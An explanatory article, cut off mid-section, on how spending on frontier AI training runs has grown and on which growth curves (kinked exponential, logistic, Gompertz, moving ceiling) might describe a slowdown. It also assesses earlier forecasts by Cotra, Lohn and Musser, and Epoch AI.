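# Slower-than-Exponential Growth in Frontier AI Training Spending: Models, Limits and Signals

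## Training spending and how fast it has grown

Training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model means adjusting its billions of numerical parameters step by step until it predicts its training data well. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Researchers measure this computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Models have improved fairly predictably with more compute, so developers have made each generation of runs much larger than the last.

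Training spending, the dollar cost of the computing behind the largest runs, has grown several-fold a year for about a decade. Many forecasters extend that rate forward without adjusting it for any limit, which researchers call naive extrapolation. The alternative is slower-than-exponential growth, where spending rises by a smaller factor each year or levels off. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending and partly through better hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* database, so slower growth in spending would probably slow the growth of compute too.

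### Four measures of spending

Journalists and forecasters often quote a single figure for "AI spending". It can refer to any of four quantities, the largest of which is at least a thousand times the smallest.

The smallest measure of training spending is the cost of one final training run, which produces the model a company releases. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) pays for much more computing than that, because it also runs smaller experiments, generates synthetic data, trains models it never releases, and serves finished models to customers (inference). All of this makes up its yearly compute bill. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million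 went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), own most of the world's AI computing and rent some of it to developers. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on buildings, power equipment and chips. A hyperscaler buys a chip once and then collects rent on it for years, so capex comes earlier than the developers' payments. Capex also covers much computing that frontier developers never use. AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and most AI compute probably went to uses other than frontier AI.

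World spending on AI chips covers every buyer but excludes buildings and power supply. It overlaps heavily with hyperscaler capex but doesn't include all of it. The five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Growth can slow in one measure of spending while it continues in another. A developer could hold its total compute spending steady and still double spending on its largest training run by cutting back on experiments. Hyperscalers could reduce capex while developers keep training larger models on chips already installed. Any claim that spending has or has not slowed therefore needs a stated measure.

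### Amortised cost and purchase cost

Even for a single run, the dollar figure depends on how the hardware is counted. The purchase cost is the full price of the hardware the run used. The amortised cost is the value that hardware loses during the run, plus electricity, since the chips can be used for other work afterwards. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the purchase cost was about $800 million and the amortised cost was about $40 million.

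Both estimates are from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, the most detailed public study of the question. Their model starts from the price of the accelerator chip. Where they have only a single-chip price, they multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 for the network that links servers into a cluster. They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve on it, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). A chip is then worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The cost of a run follows from a short formula:

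*amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

The divisor is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. A three-month run on chips released a year earlier is charged about 6% of their purchase price, which is why the two measures can differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. Purchase cost better indicates the capital a newcomer would have to raise, while amortised cost is closer to what the run costs an established developer.

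Accelerator chips make up 44% of the amortised cost on average, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The cost model omits the data-centre building, the purchase of training data, and salaries. For four AI models that Cottier and colleagues studied more closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost when equity pay was included.

The growth estimate comes from fitting a constant growth rate to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release. Amortised cost rose 2.4x a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x), doubling roughly every nine months. Individual models scatter widely around the fitted line, which explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

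As a check, the same researchers priced each run at what a cloud company would have charged to rent the chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same pace, 2.5x a year, as did purchase costs. The growth estimate depends more on whether it includes models trained on Google's in-house chips, which have no market price. Without those models, growth rises to about 3x a year.

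The choice of method affects the estimated growth rate much less than the dollar level, so cost figures from different sources should be compared with care. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. That figure and the $40 million estimate may be compatible, because they may cover different costs. Cottier and colleagues put amortised hardware for GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, at $90 million before salaries.

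### Spending, price-performance and compute

Compute equals dollars spent multiplied by compute bought per dollar, and the second of these is the price-performance of the chips. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

*growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance*

According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compute for training frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that spending grows about 3.4x a year, close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5x for training costs. Because all three numbers come from one institute, the match shows that they are consistent more than it independently confirms them.

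This result is also partly due to luck. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4x to 6x, which implies spending growth of 2.7x to 4.0x. The figures also cover different periods. Price-performance improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new purchases. Dividing compute growth by price-performance growth over a single year could therefore give a misleading estimate of spending growth.

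The older rate of 2.4x a year, which Epoch AI still gives in its list of model costs, fits these numbers poorly. Combined with price-performance growth of 1.49x, it would yield compute growth of 3.6x, below the bottom of the interval. This is partly because the 2.4x estimate by Cottier and colleagues includes game-playing and image models and begins in 2016, whereas the 5x figure covers language models since 2020. They also measured hardware progress at 32-bit precision, which left out the one-time gains from switching to faster, less precise number formats. About 3.5x is the better estimate for the largest language models of recent years, though 2.4x is more carefully derived as a rate for the whole decade.

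The identity also implies that if training budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the present pace, training compute would still grow 1.49x a year. At that rate, the increase that now takes one year would take about four.

### The costliest runs

Epoch AI publishes a list of amortised cost estimates for individual models. These are the entries that matter most for the trend at the top, in 2023 dollars:

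| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
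| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

The list probably understates the maximum for 2024. OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $500 million together, and the largest of them very likely exceeded Meta's $50 million. It is unclear how much of that total went to GPT-4.5. The best available figure for 2025 is Grok 4's $500 million.

Denain and Wu's formula for converting FLOP into dollars provides a rough check on that number. It divides a run's compute by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) to get chip-hours, then multiplies those by an hourly rental price. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4 would have needed some 400 million hours on chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, at a cost of $800 million. Rental prices usually give higher totals than amortisation, so the two estimates are compatible. But outsiders rarely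 know the utilisation, and halving it would double the cost.

No comparable estimate exists for 2026. If the cost of the most expensive training run grew 2.4x to 3.5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach $1.7 billion to $3 billion in December 2026. That range is an extrapolation, so it is not evidence that the trend has held.

Public data on frontier training runs has become very sparse. The cost list has only two entries after July 2024, both from xAI. It has no OpenAI model later than GPT-4, no Google model later than Gemini 1.5 Pro of February 2024, and no Anthropic models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, the first being Grok-3 in February 2025, but nobody outside the companies can check whether that many have.

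In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots the highest training cost estimate to date for each month up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. The record grew about 3x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, but about 2.1x a year between GPT-4 and July 2026, because there was no new record in the final year. The lower rate could reflect a lasting slowdown, but the data would look the same if training runs had kept growing and companies had stopped disclosing enough to estimate their cost.

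In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and gave a first snapshot of its own allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Developers' compute bills

Outsiders know much more about what developers spend on computing in a year than about what any one training run costs. They learned a lot about annual spending in late 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of its stock-market listing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion annualised, which is growth of about 4x a year.

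OpenAI's cloud bill has grown about 3x a year by the same analysis, from a larger base. According to Epoch AI, reports during 2025 projected a bill of more than $15 billion for that year, around three times the 2024 level, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter added $9.863 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined. According to figures Sacra took from the company's filing, the total for the first nine months was $18.808 billion, 4.3 times the $4.381 billion recorded in the same months of 2025. This series therefore showed no sign of slowing growth as of September 2026.

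Growth in Anthropic's compute spending is not a direct measure of growth in its training spending, because the total includes inference, which rises with the number of customers. Epoch estimates that research took roughly 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share has fallen since, training budgets have grown more slowly than the total.

Price changes also affect how closely spending tracks compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the quarter's loss to $5 billion of computing that Anthropic bought on short-term contracts. This capacity made up around half of the quarter's bill and cost more per unit of compute than Anthropic's usual supply. In the identity above, spending growth therefore overstated compute growth.

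The annualised figure is also a run rate, not a year's spending. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, Anthropic would spend about $29 billion in calendar 2026.

### Exponential growth and a naive extrapolation

Spending grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at S₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is S₀ × gᵗ. On a plot with linear axes, the curve looks almost flat for years and then climbs steeply, and it is hard to see whether the growth rate has changed.

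Analysts therefore use a log plot, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten. Taking logarithms turns the formula into

*log₁₀ S(t) = log₁₀ S₀ + t × log₁₀ g*

which is the equation of a straight line. The slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, was describing a plot of this kind when he told Meyer in 2024, "It's still a straight line, and it keeps pointing up."

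A slowdown in growth makes the line on a log plot less steep, but raw dollar figures can hide it. Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year and its annual growth falls from 4x to 2x. Its spending still rises by $40 billion the next year, $80 billion the year after and $160 billion in the third year. Each increase is a record, even though the slope on the log plot has halved.

The growth rates given so far compare as follows:

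| Series | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost, frontier models, 2016–2023 | 2.4x | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 33x |
| OpenAI's compute bill | 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81x |
| Training cost, latest estimate | 3.5x | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 150x |
| Anthropic's compute bill | 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 256x |
| Training compute, language models since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625x |

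The last column shows where naive extrapolation becomes implausible. If Anthropic's annualised spending of $40 billion grew 4x a year, the company would spend $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two, and $2.56 trillion after three, well over twice the level that worldwide AI capex was approaching in 2026. After four years, in late 2030, this single developer would be spending $10.24 trillion.

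Nobody expects Anthropic's spending to keep growing at its present rate until the end of 2030, which would require the world economy to change beyond recognition. The calculation gives a date by which growth must slow, but it is much less useful for predicting when that will happen or by how much. At 3x a year, the same $40 billion would reach $3.2 trillion in four years, and at 2.4x about $1.3 trillion. The present rate would lead to about eight times as much spending as the 2.4x rate over the same period.

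Spending on single training runs starts from a much lower base and has more room to grow, but the same reasoning applies to it with a delay. In 2023 Lennart Heim, who then led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer reports him as saying that a run costing 1% of GDP would have to yield a very capable model to justify the money.

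In 2024, Epoch projected that the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Epoch's Sevilla called the median path "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and distinguished it from a forecast that weighs everything known. To make such a forecast, one has to decide when growth will slow and what shape the curve will take afterwards.

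## Growth curves that slow down

A curve's relative growth rate is its yearly rate of increase at a given moment divided by its level at that moment. In exponential growth this rate is constant. For spending that multiplies by 3.5 each year, it is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.25. Growth is slower than exponential, in the strict sense, only when the rate falls over time. A forecast with a lower but constant rate is therefore still exponential, even if it lies far below the naive extrapolation. Slower-than-exponential growth curves downward on a log plot, and *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, a paper on forecasting epidemics, gives this as a visual test for the early phase of an outbreak.

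### Curves without a ceiling

The simplest alternative to naive extrapolation keeps the exponential form and lowers the rate:

*S(t) = S₀ × hᵗ, with h smaller than the past growth factor g*

S₀ is again initial spending. A forecaster who uses this curve believes that the recent pace was unusual and that spending gets no harder to raise as it grows. Replacing the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI reports with the 2.4x from Cottier and colleagues is a change of this kind.

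A kinked exponential has one growth factor, g₁, before a date T and another, g₂, after it:

*S(t) = S₀ × g₁ᵗ up to T, then S₀ × g₁ᵀ × g₂ᵗ⁻ᵀ*

In this model, the growth rate drops once, at time T, and then stays constant. Spending grows exponentially both before and after T, so a log plot shows two straight segments that meet at T. The model suits a single lasting change in conditions. For example, developers might use up the cash that investors had set aside for them, after which their budgets could rise only as fast as their revenue.

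Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have roughly followed this pattern, growing about 6x a year in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use OpenAI's spending forecasts to project a similar path, with the company's research compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the projected slowdown comes entirely from slower growth in spending.

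Neither curve has an upper limit. Spending that started at $12 billion and grew only 1.5x a year would pass $1 trillion within 11 years.

The growth rate can also fall continuously without the curve having a ceiling. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, describe a generalized-growth model for epidemics that does this:

*dS/dt = r × Sᵖ, with p between 0 and 1*

The left side is the increase per year, r sets the initial pace, and p determines how strongly growth slows as the total rises. With p = 1 the curve is exponential, and with p = 0 it rises by the same amount every year. Chowell and colleagues expect values between 0 and 1 for diseases such as Ebola, which spreads through close contact, so each patient can infect only a limited set of people. Applied to training spending, the model assumes that each further percentage increase is harder to achieve than the last,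 but that spending has no upper limit.

### Curves with a ceiling

The best-known curve that saturates is the logistic, an S-shaped curve with the formula

*S(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/S₀ − 1) × e⁻ʳᵗ)*

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when spending is far below it. When spending is S, the growth rate is r × (1 − S/K), so it is 10% below r when spending reaches a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below r at half the ceiling. The yearly dollar increase is largest at that midpoint, called the inflection point, and the curve is symmetric around it.

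Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, says that logistic growth requires something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. Training spending meets the first condition better than the second. The amount companies can afford to spend depends partly on revenue from their models, and larger training runs may increase that revenue, so the niche could grow as spending fills it.

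The Gompertz curve has the same start and the same ceiling but approaches the ceiling differently:

*S(t) = K × exp(−ln(K/S₀) × e⁻ᶜᵗ)*

Here c is the rate at which the growth rate decays. The growth rate starts at c × ln(K/S₀) and shrinks by the same percentage every year. On a log plot, the curve covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling each year, so each further factor of ten takes longer than the one before. The model's inflection point is at 36.8% of the ceiling (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017, *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*). Benjamin Gompertz devised the model in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age, and from the 1920s forecasters used it for railway traffic, tobacco sales and demand for cars.

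A Gompertz forecast of spending assumes that friction builds from the start, long before any resource runs short. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes one possible source of this friction. In the model, supply chain and production bottlenecks make the cost of adding compute rise more than quadratically with the pace of investment, so rapid expansion is expensive even when the ceiling is far away.

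The logistic and Gompertz curves both belong to the Richards family, whose growth rate is r × (1 − (S/K)ᵝ). *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* shows that setting β to 1 gives the logistic, and that the standard Gompertz is the limit as β approaches zero. Values of β above 1 make the slowdown later and more abrupt. There is no theoretical reason to expect training spending to follow any particular β.

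In the last of the standard forms, spending grows exponentially until it reaches a ceiling that itself grows with GDP:

*S(t) = the smaller of S₀ × gᵗ and K₀ × (1 + γ)ᵗ*

K₀ is today's ceiling on spending and γ is the yearly growth rate of GDP. The assumption is that investors will commit up to a certain share of the economy and that nothing slows them before they get there. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a ceiling of this kind in a 2020 forecast. The curve is a kinked exponential, except that the forecaster chooses the spending level at the kink and the date follows from it. After the kink, spending stays at a fixed share of GDP, so it keeps rising in dollars as GDP grows.

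A ceiling can also move in jumps. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) models a population whose limit rises along its own S-curve as new technologies spread. One such rise seemed to account for the population histories of England and of Japan. A new and very profitable use of AI could similarly raise the limit on training spending.

### One example through all the curves

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today and spending initially grows 3.5x a year. The starting cost is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts next-generation runs at $1 billion to $10 billion. Let the ceiling be $300 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP. The logistic then has r = 1.25, and the Gompertz needs c = 1.25 ÷ ln 300 = 0.22 to start at almost the same pace. Growth on the kinked curve drops to 1.5x a year after year 2, the generalized-growth curve has p = 0.8, and the moving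 ceiling rises 3% a year.

Spending on the largest run, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Curve | After 2 years | 3 years | 4.55 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3.5x | 12.3 | 42.9 | 299 | 1,838 | 22,519 |
| Exponential, 2.4x | 5.8 | 13.8 | 54 | 191 | 1,101 |
| Kinked, 3.5x then 1.5x | 12.3 | 18.4 | 34 | 62 | 140 |
| Generalized growth, p = 0.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 45 | 98 | 245 |
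| Logistic | 11.8 | 37.6 | 150 | 258 | 296 |
| Gompertz | 7.6 | 15.7 | 37 | 65 | 112 |
| Exponential to a moving ceiling | 12.3 | 42.9 | 299 | 358 | 380 |

The logistic reaches its midpoint at 4.55 years, and until shortly before then it is very hard to tell from the exponential. It is 4% lower than the exponential after two years and 12% lower after three. These gaps are much smaller than the 60% difference between the two cost estimates for Grok 4, $500 million and $800 million. The logistic's annual growth factors over the first five years are 3.5, 3.4, 3.2, 2.7 and 1.9, so most of the slowdown happens within about two years.

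The Gompertz curve slows almost at once, growing 3.1x in the first year, 2.5x in the second and 2.1x in the third. If training spending followed this path, a careful observer would have a fair chance of noticing the slowdown early, but could not infer a ceiling from it. The generalized-growth curve stays within about 5% of the Gompertz curve for three years, yet it has no ceiling. It passes $300 billion after eight and a half years and keeps rising.

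Over a few years, the shape of the curve matters at least as much as the ceiling, which is what forecasters tend to argue about. Doubling the ceiling from $300 billion to $600 billion raises the logistic's value at 4.55 years from $150 billion to $200 billion, and the Gompertz's from $37 billion to about $44 billion. Switching from the logistic to the Gompertz at an unchanged ceiling cuts spending at that date to about a quarter. Even with a ceiling of $3 trillion, the Gompertz gives only $59 billion. The ceiling matters more later. By year 8 the logistic has nearly reached it, and doubling it would roughly double spending.

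Small variations within one type of curve can matter too. The standard Gompertz curve implies implausibly fast growth at very small sizes, so *Geometric analysis* models tumours with a bounded version that grows exponentially up to 37% of the ceiling and then follows the Gompertz. With the numbers above, the bounded curve reaches $207 billion at 4.55 years, more than five times the standard curve's value and well above the logistic's. The description "Gompertz growth to $300 billion" therefore leaves out which version is used, and that choice affects the result more than doubling the ceiling would.

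### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The example assumed a known ceiling. In practice nobody knows the ceiling, and estimating it by fitting an S-curve to past spending usually fails. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Early observations contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the damping that eventually stops growth, because the damping has hardly begun.

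They illustrate the problem with a curve that grows exponentially to half its ceiling and only then slows. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches its halfway point, so even unlimited, perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. With the numbers used above, spending on such a curve would grow 3.5x a year for four years, to $150 billion, before slowing.

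A true logistic is less extreme, since it slows slightly from the start, and three perfect observations would determine it. Noise removes most of this advantage. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) inferred the ceiling of simulated logistic growth from early- and middle-phase observations. The confidence region was extremely wide, even though the model was correct.

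Logistic fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection came. Estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds. Modis, who has fitted logistic curves for decades and defends them as a forecasting tool, agrees that fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest resulting ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

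Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that observations covering at least half the curve, each accurate to within 10%, determine the ceiling to within 20% at 90% confidence. The data on training spending are far from meeting either condition. If the ceiling were $300 billion, the $500 million estimated for Grok 4 would be less than 0.2% of it. Cost estimates for single runs also have uncertainties well above 10%.

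The rule also applies only if growth is logistic. If spending instead follows the Gompertz curve in the table, a forecaster could still draw a logistic through its values at years 0, 2 and 4. The logistic would miss the values at years 1 and 3 by only about 7%, so it would look like a good fit, and the observations would cover two-thirds of the fitted curve. Its ceiling would be $42 billion, with an error of at most about $8 billion by the rule of thumb, but the real ceiling would be $300 billion.

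Some forecasters have more confidence in estimated ceilings. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a review by Meade and Islam (2001), found that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are a difficult benchmark to beat, and that no single curve is best for all processes. The finding about ceilings probably carries over poorly to training spending, because the market for a new product has a fairly definite size, such as the number of households, and a budget for training runs does not.

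A recent dispute about AI capabilities involved the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a human would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential. But they measured error in the time horizon rather than its logarithm, so the few most recent models largely determined the fit. They acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either curve.

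Scott Alexander recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model was already far off the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's plot, which ran until May 2026, still showed an exponential rise. This is strong evidence against that inflection date but weak evidence about when growth will eventually slow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, found that four curves fit the time horizons about equally well. The exponential curve reached month-long tasks in September 2028 on average, while the saturating curve almost never reached them.

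Alexander proposes that people who know nothing about the process behind a trend should, as a default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For AI progress since 2019, this gives seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. For training spending that has grown for a decade, the rule would give even odds of another decade. At 3.5x a year, a $500 million run would by then become a $138 trillion one, more than the world economy produces in a year. Alexander recommends the rule only for cases of true ignorance. Much is known about what training runs cost and who pays for them, and this is a better guide to the spending ceiling than the past curve.

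### Growth can also accelerate

The curves above all lie at or below the naive extrapolation, but growth rates can rise as well as fall. In the generalized-growth formula, any p above 1 makes growth faster than exponential. With p = 1.05, the example gives $14.5 billion after two years, 19% more than the exponential, and $820 billion after 4.55 years, nearly three times the exponential figure. The formula reaches infinity in year 16. No real quantity can do that, so such a curve can only describe a limited period.

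Mild acceleration is as hard to detect early as a mild slowdown. Part of the gap between the 2.4x and 3.5x estimates of training cost growth could be acceleration. The evidence for acceleration is somewhat better in capabilities. One of the four curves in the reanalysis of METR's data could bend either way, and the best fit bent upward. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its capability index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If better models bring in revenue faster, spending could accelerate too, until some other limit applies.

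Human population growth shows that growth can accelerate for a long time and then slow. According to Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), the growth rate rose with the size of the population for at least a few hundred years, because ingenuity, technology and fossil fuels kept raising the number of people the planet could support. That relationship stopped holding during the 1950s.

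## Earlier forecasts of slower growth and how they turned out

Between 2020 and early 2023, researchers and forecasters published five notable estimates of how growth in AI training would slow. Some were for spending and others for compute, but in all five the fast growth of the 2010s gave way to a much slower pace. Enough time has passed to check their predictions for the first few years.

### A path towards 1% of GDP

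Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best known of these forecasts in 2020. In her "biological anchors" report, she estimated when someone could afford enough compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy, so she had to forecast the most anyone would pay for a single training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects her arguments.

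Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Compute had been growing very fast, companies such as Google had the money, and she thought enthusiasm for deep learning would lead several firms to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. She also assumed that the largest runs went unreported.

For the years after 2025, she worked backwards from an endpoint. She thought that by 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model. She expected the whole project to cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double every 2.3 years, and her model used a doubling time of two years. She capped long-run spending at 1% of the richest country's GDP, roughly the scale of the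 Manhattan and Apollo projects, and let the cap grow 3% a year.

The slowdown in Cotra's forecast therefore came from her choice of endpoint. She did not identify anything that would hold spending back from 2025 onwards. If she had assumed that a company would be willing to pay $100 billion in 2032 instead of 2040, her forecast would have risen much faster.

### A trend extended until it breaks

In 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 11.5x a year, doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long that growth could last in *AI and Compute*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimated the cost of continuing the trend at Google's cloud prices, at which training GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million.

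On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By May 2023 the largest model would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and by June 2026 more than US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

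A calculation based on chip supply gave a similar date. They generously estimated that 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed all of these chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only about 11 months, because compute on the trend line doubles every 3.4 months.

They also thought the slowdown might already have started. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date, and even a trillion-parameter model released in October 2021 would have been a year behind the trend. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, made the same point, since a training run on the trend line would by then have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute.

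Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling would not last. Grok 4 used about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days in 2025 (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), roughly a thousandth of what that trend would have required. They gave no growth rate for the period after the trend broke, so their accuracy on that can't be judged. Their advice to policymakers, to expect progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in compute, has held up less well. They said the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. GPT-4 appeared 14 months later with almost 70 times GPT-3's compute, and Grok 4 used over 20 times as much as GPT-4.

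### An uncertain date for the slowdown

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022), in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends in machine learning*, treated the date of the slowdown as unknown. In their data, compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with every 20 months in earlier decades. They assumed that growth would eventually return to the older pace, which matches Moore's law, the long-run rate of improvement in chips. A 20-month doubling is 1.52x a year, almost the same as the 1.49x at which chip price-performance now improves, so their slowdown would leave training budgets nearly flat.

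They built three scenarios based on the pace of hardware progress, since cheaper compute keeps fast growth affordable for longer. If the cost of computation took 12 years to fall tenfold, the six-month doubling could last another 8 years, until about 2030. It could last 12 years if the tenfold fall took 7 years and specialised chips helped too, and 18 years in the most favourable scenario. They gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, which they called best guesses.

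In each simulation, growth slides gradually from the fast rate to the slow one. The growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two, and the weight on the fast rate is

*w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (T − 2022)²))*

where T is the reversion date. Besiroglu and colleagues describe T as the point where the weight reaches one half, but this formula gives 0.61 there, so the simulated slowdown comes slightly later than they describe. For a reversion date of 2030, the difference is a little over a year.

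The median projection for the largest training run was 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP in 2025 and 10²⁸·⁷ in 2030, which implies growth of about 3.6x a year. Over the 2030s, growth falls to 2.4x a year. Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is six times the 2025 median and well above the top of the projected range for that year. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the projection does not specify a month and six months of growth would account for a factor of two. Grok 4 had also already reached the bottom of the projected range for 2030.

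Besiroglu and colleagues called these figures projections rather than their best overall guess. Their most likely slowdown date is still several years away, so the central assumption remains untested.

### Naive and adjusted forecasts side by side

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) is the fullest treatment of dollar costs from this period. Cottier, who wrote it and later led the 2024 cost study, divided each model's training compute by the compute that a dollar of hardware could deliver, assuming that chips lasted two years and ran at 35% of peak speed. Across 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022, cost grew 0.49 OOM a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about 3.1x. For a subset of 25 unusually large systems, it grew only 0.2 OOM a year, but that result depended heavily on a few early outliers.

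Cottier then asked when the largest run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. His formula was

*year reached = starting year + (log₁₀ ceiling − log₁₀ starting cost) ÷ growth in OOM a year*

The most expensive model in his data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. Naive extrapolation gives 2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49, or 2032. He published this result alongside three others:

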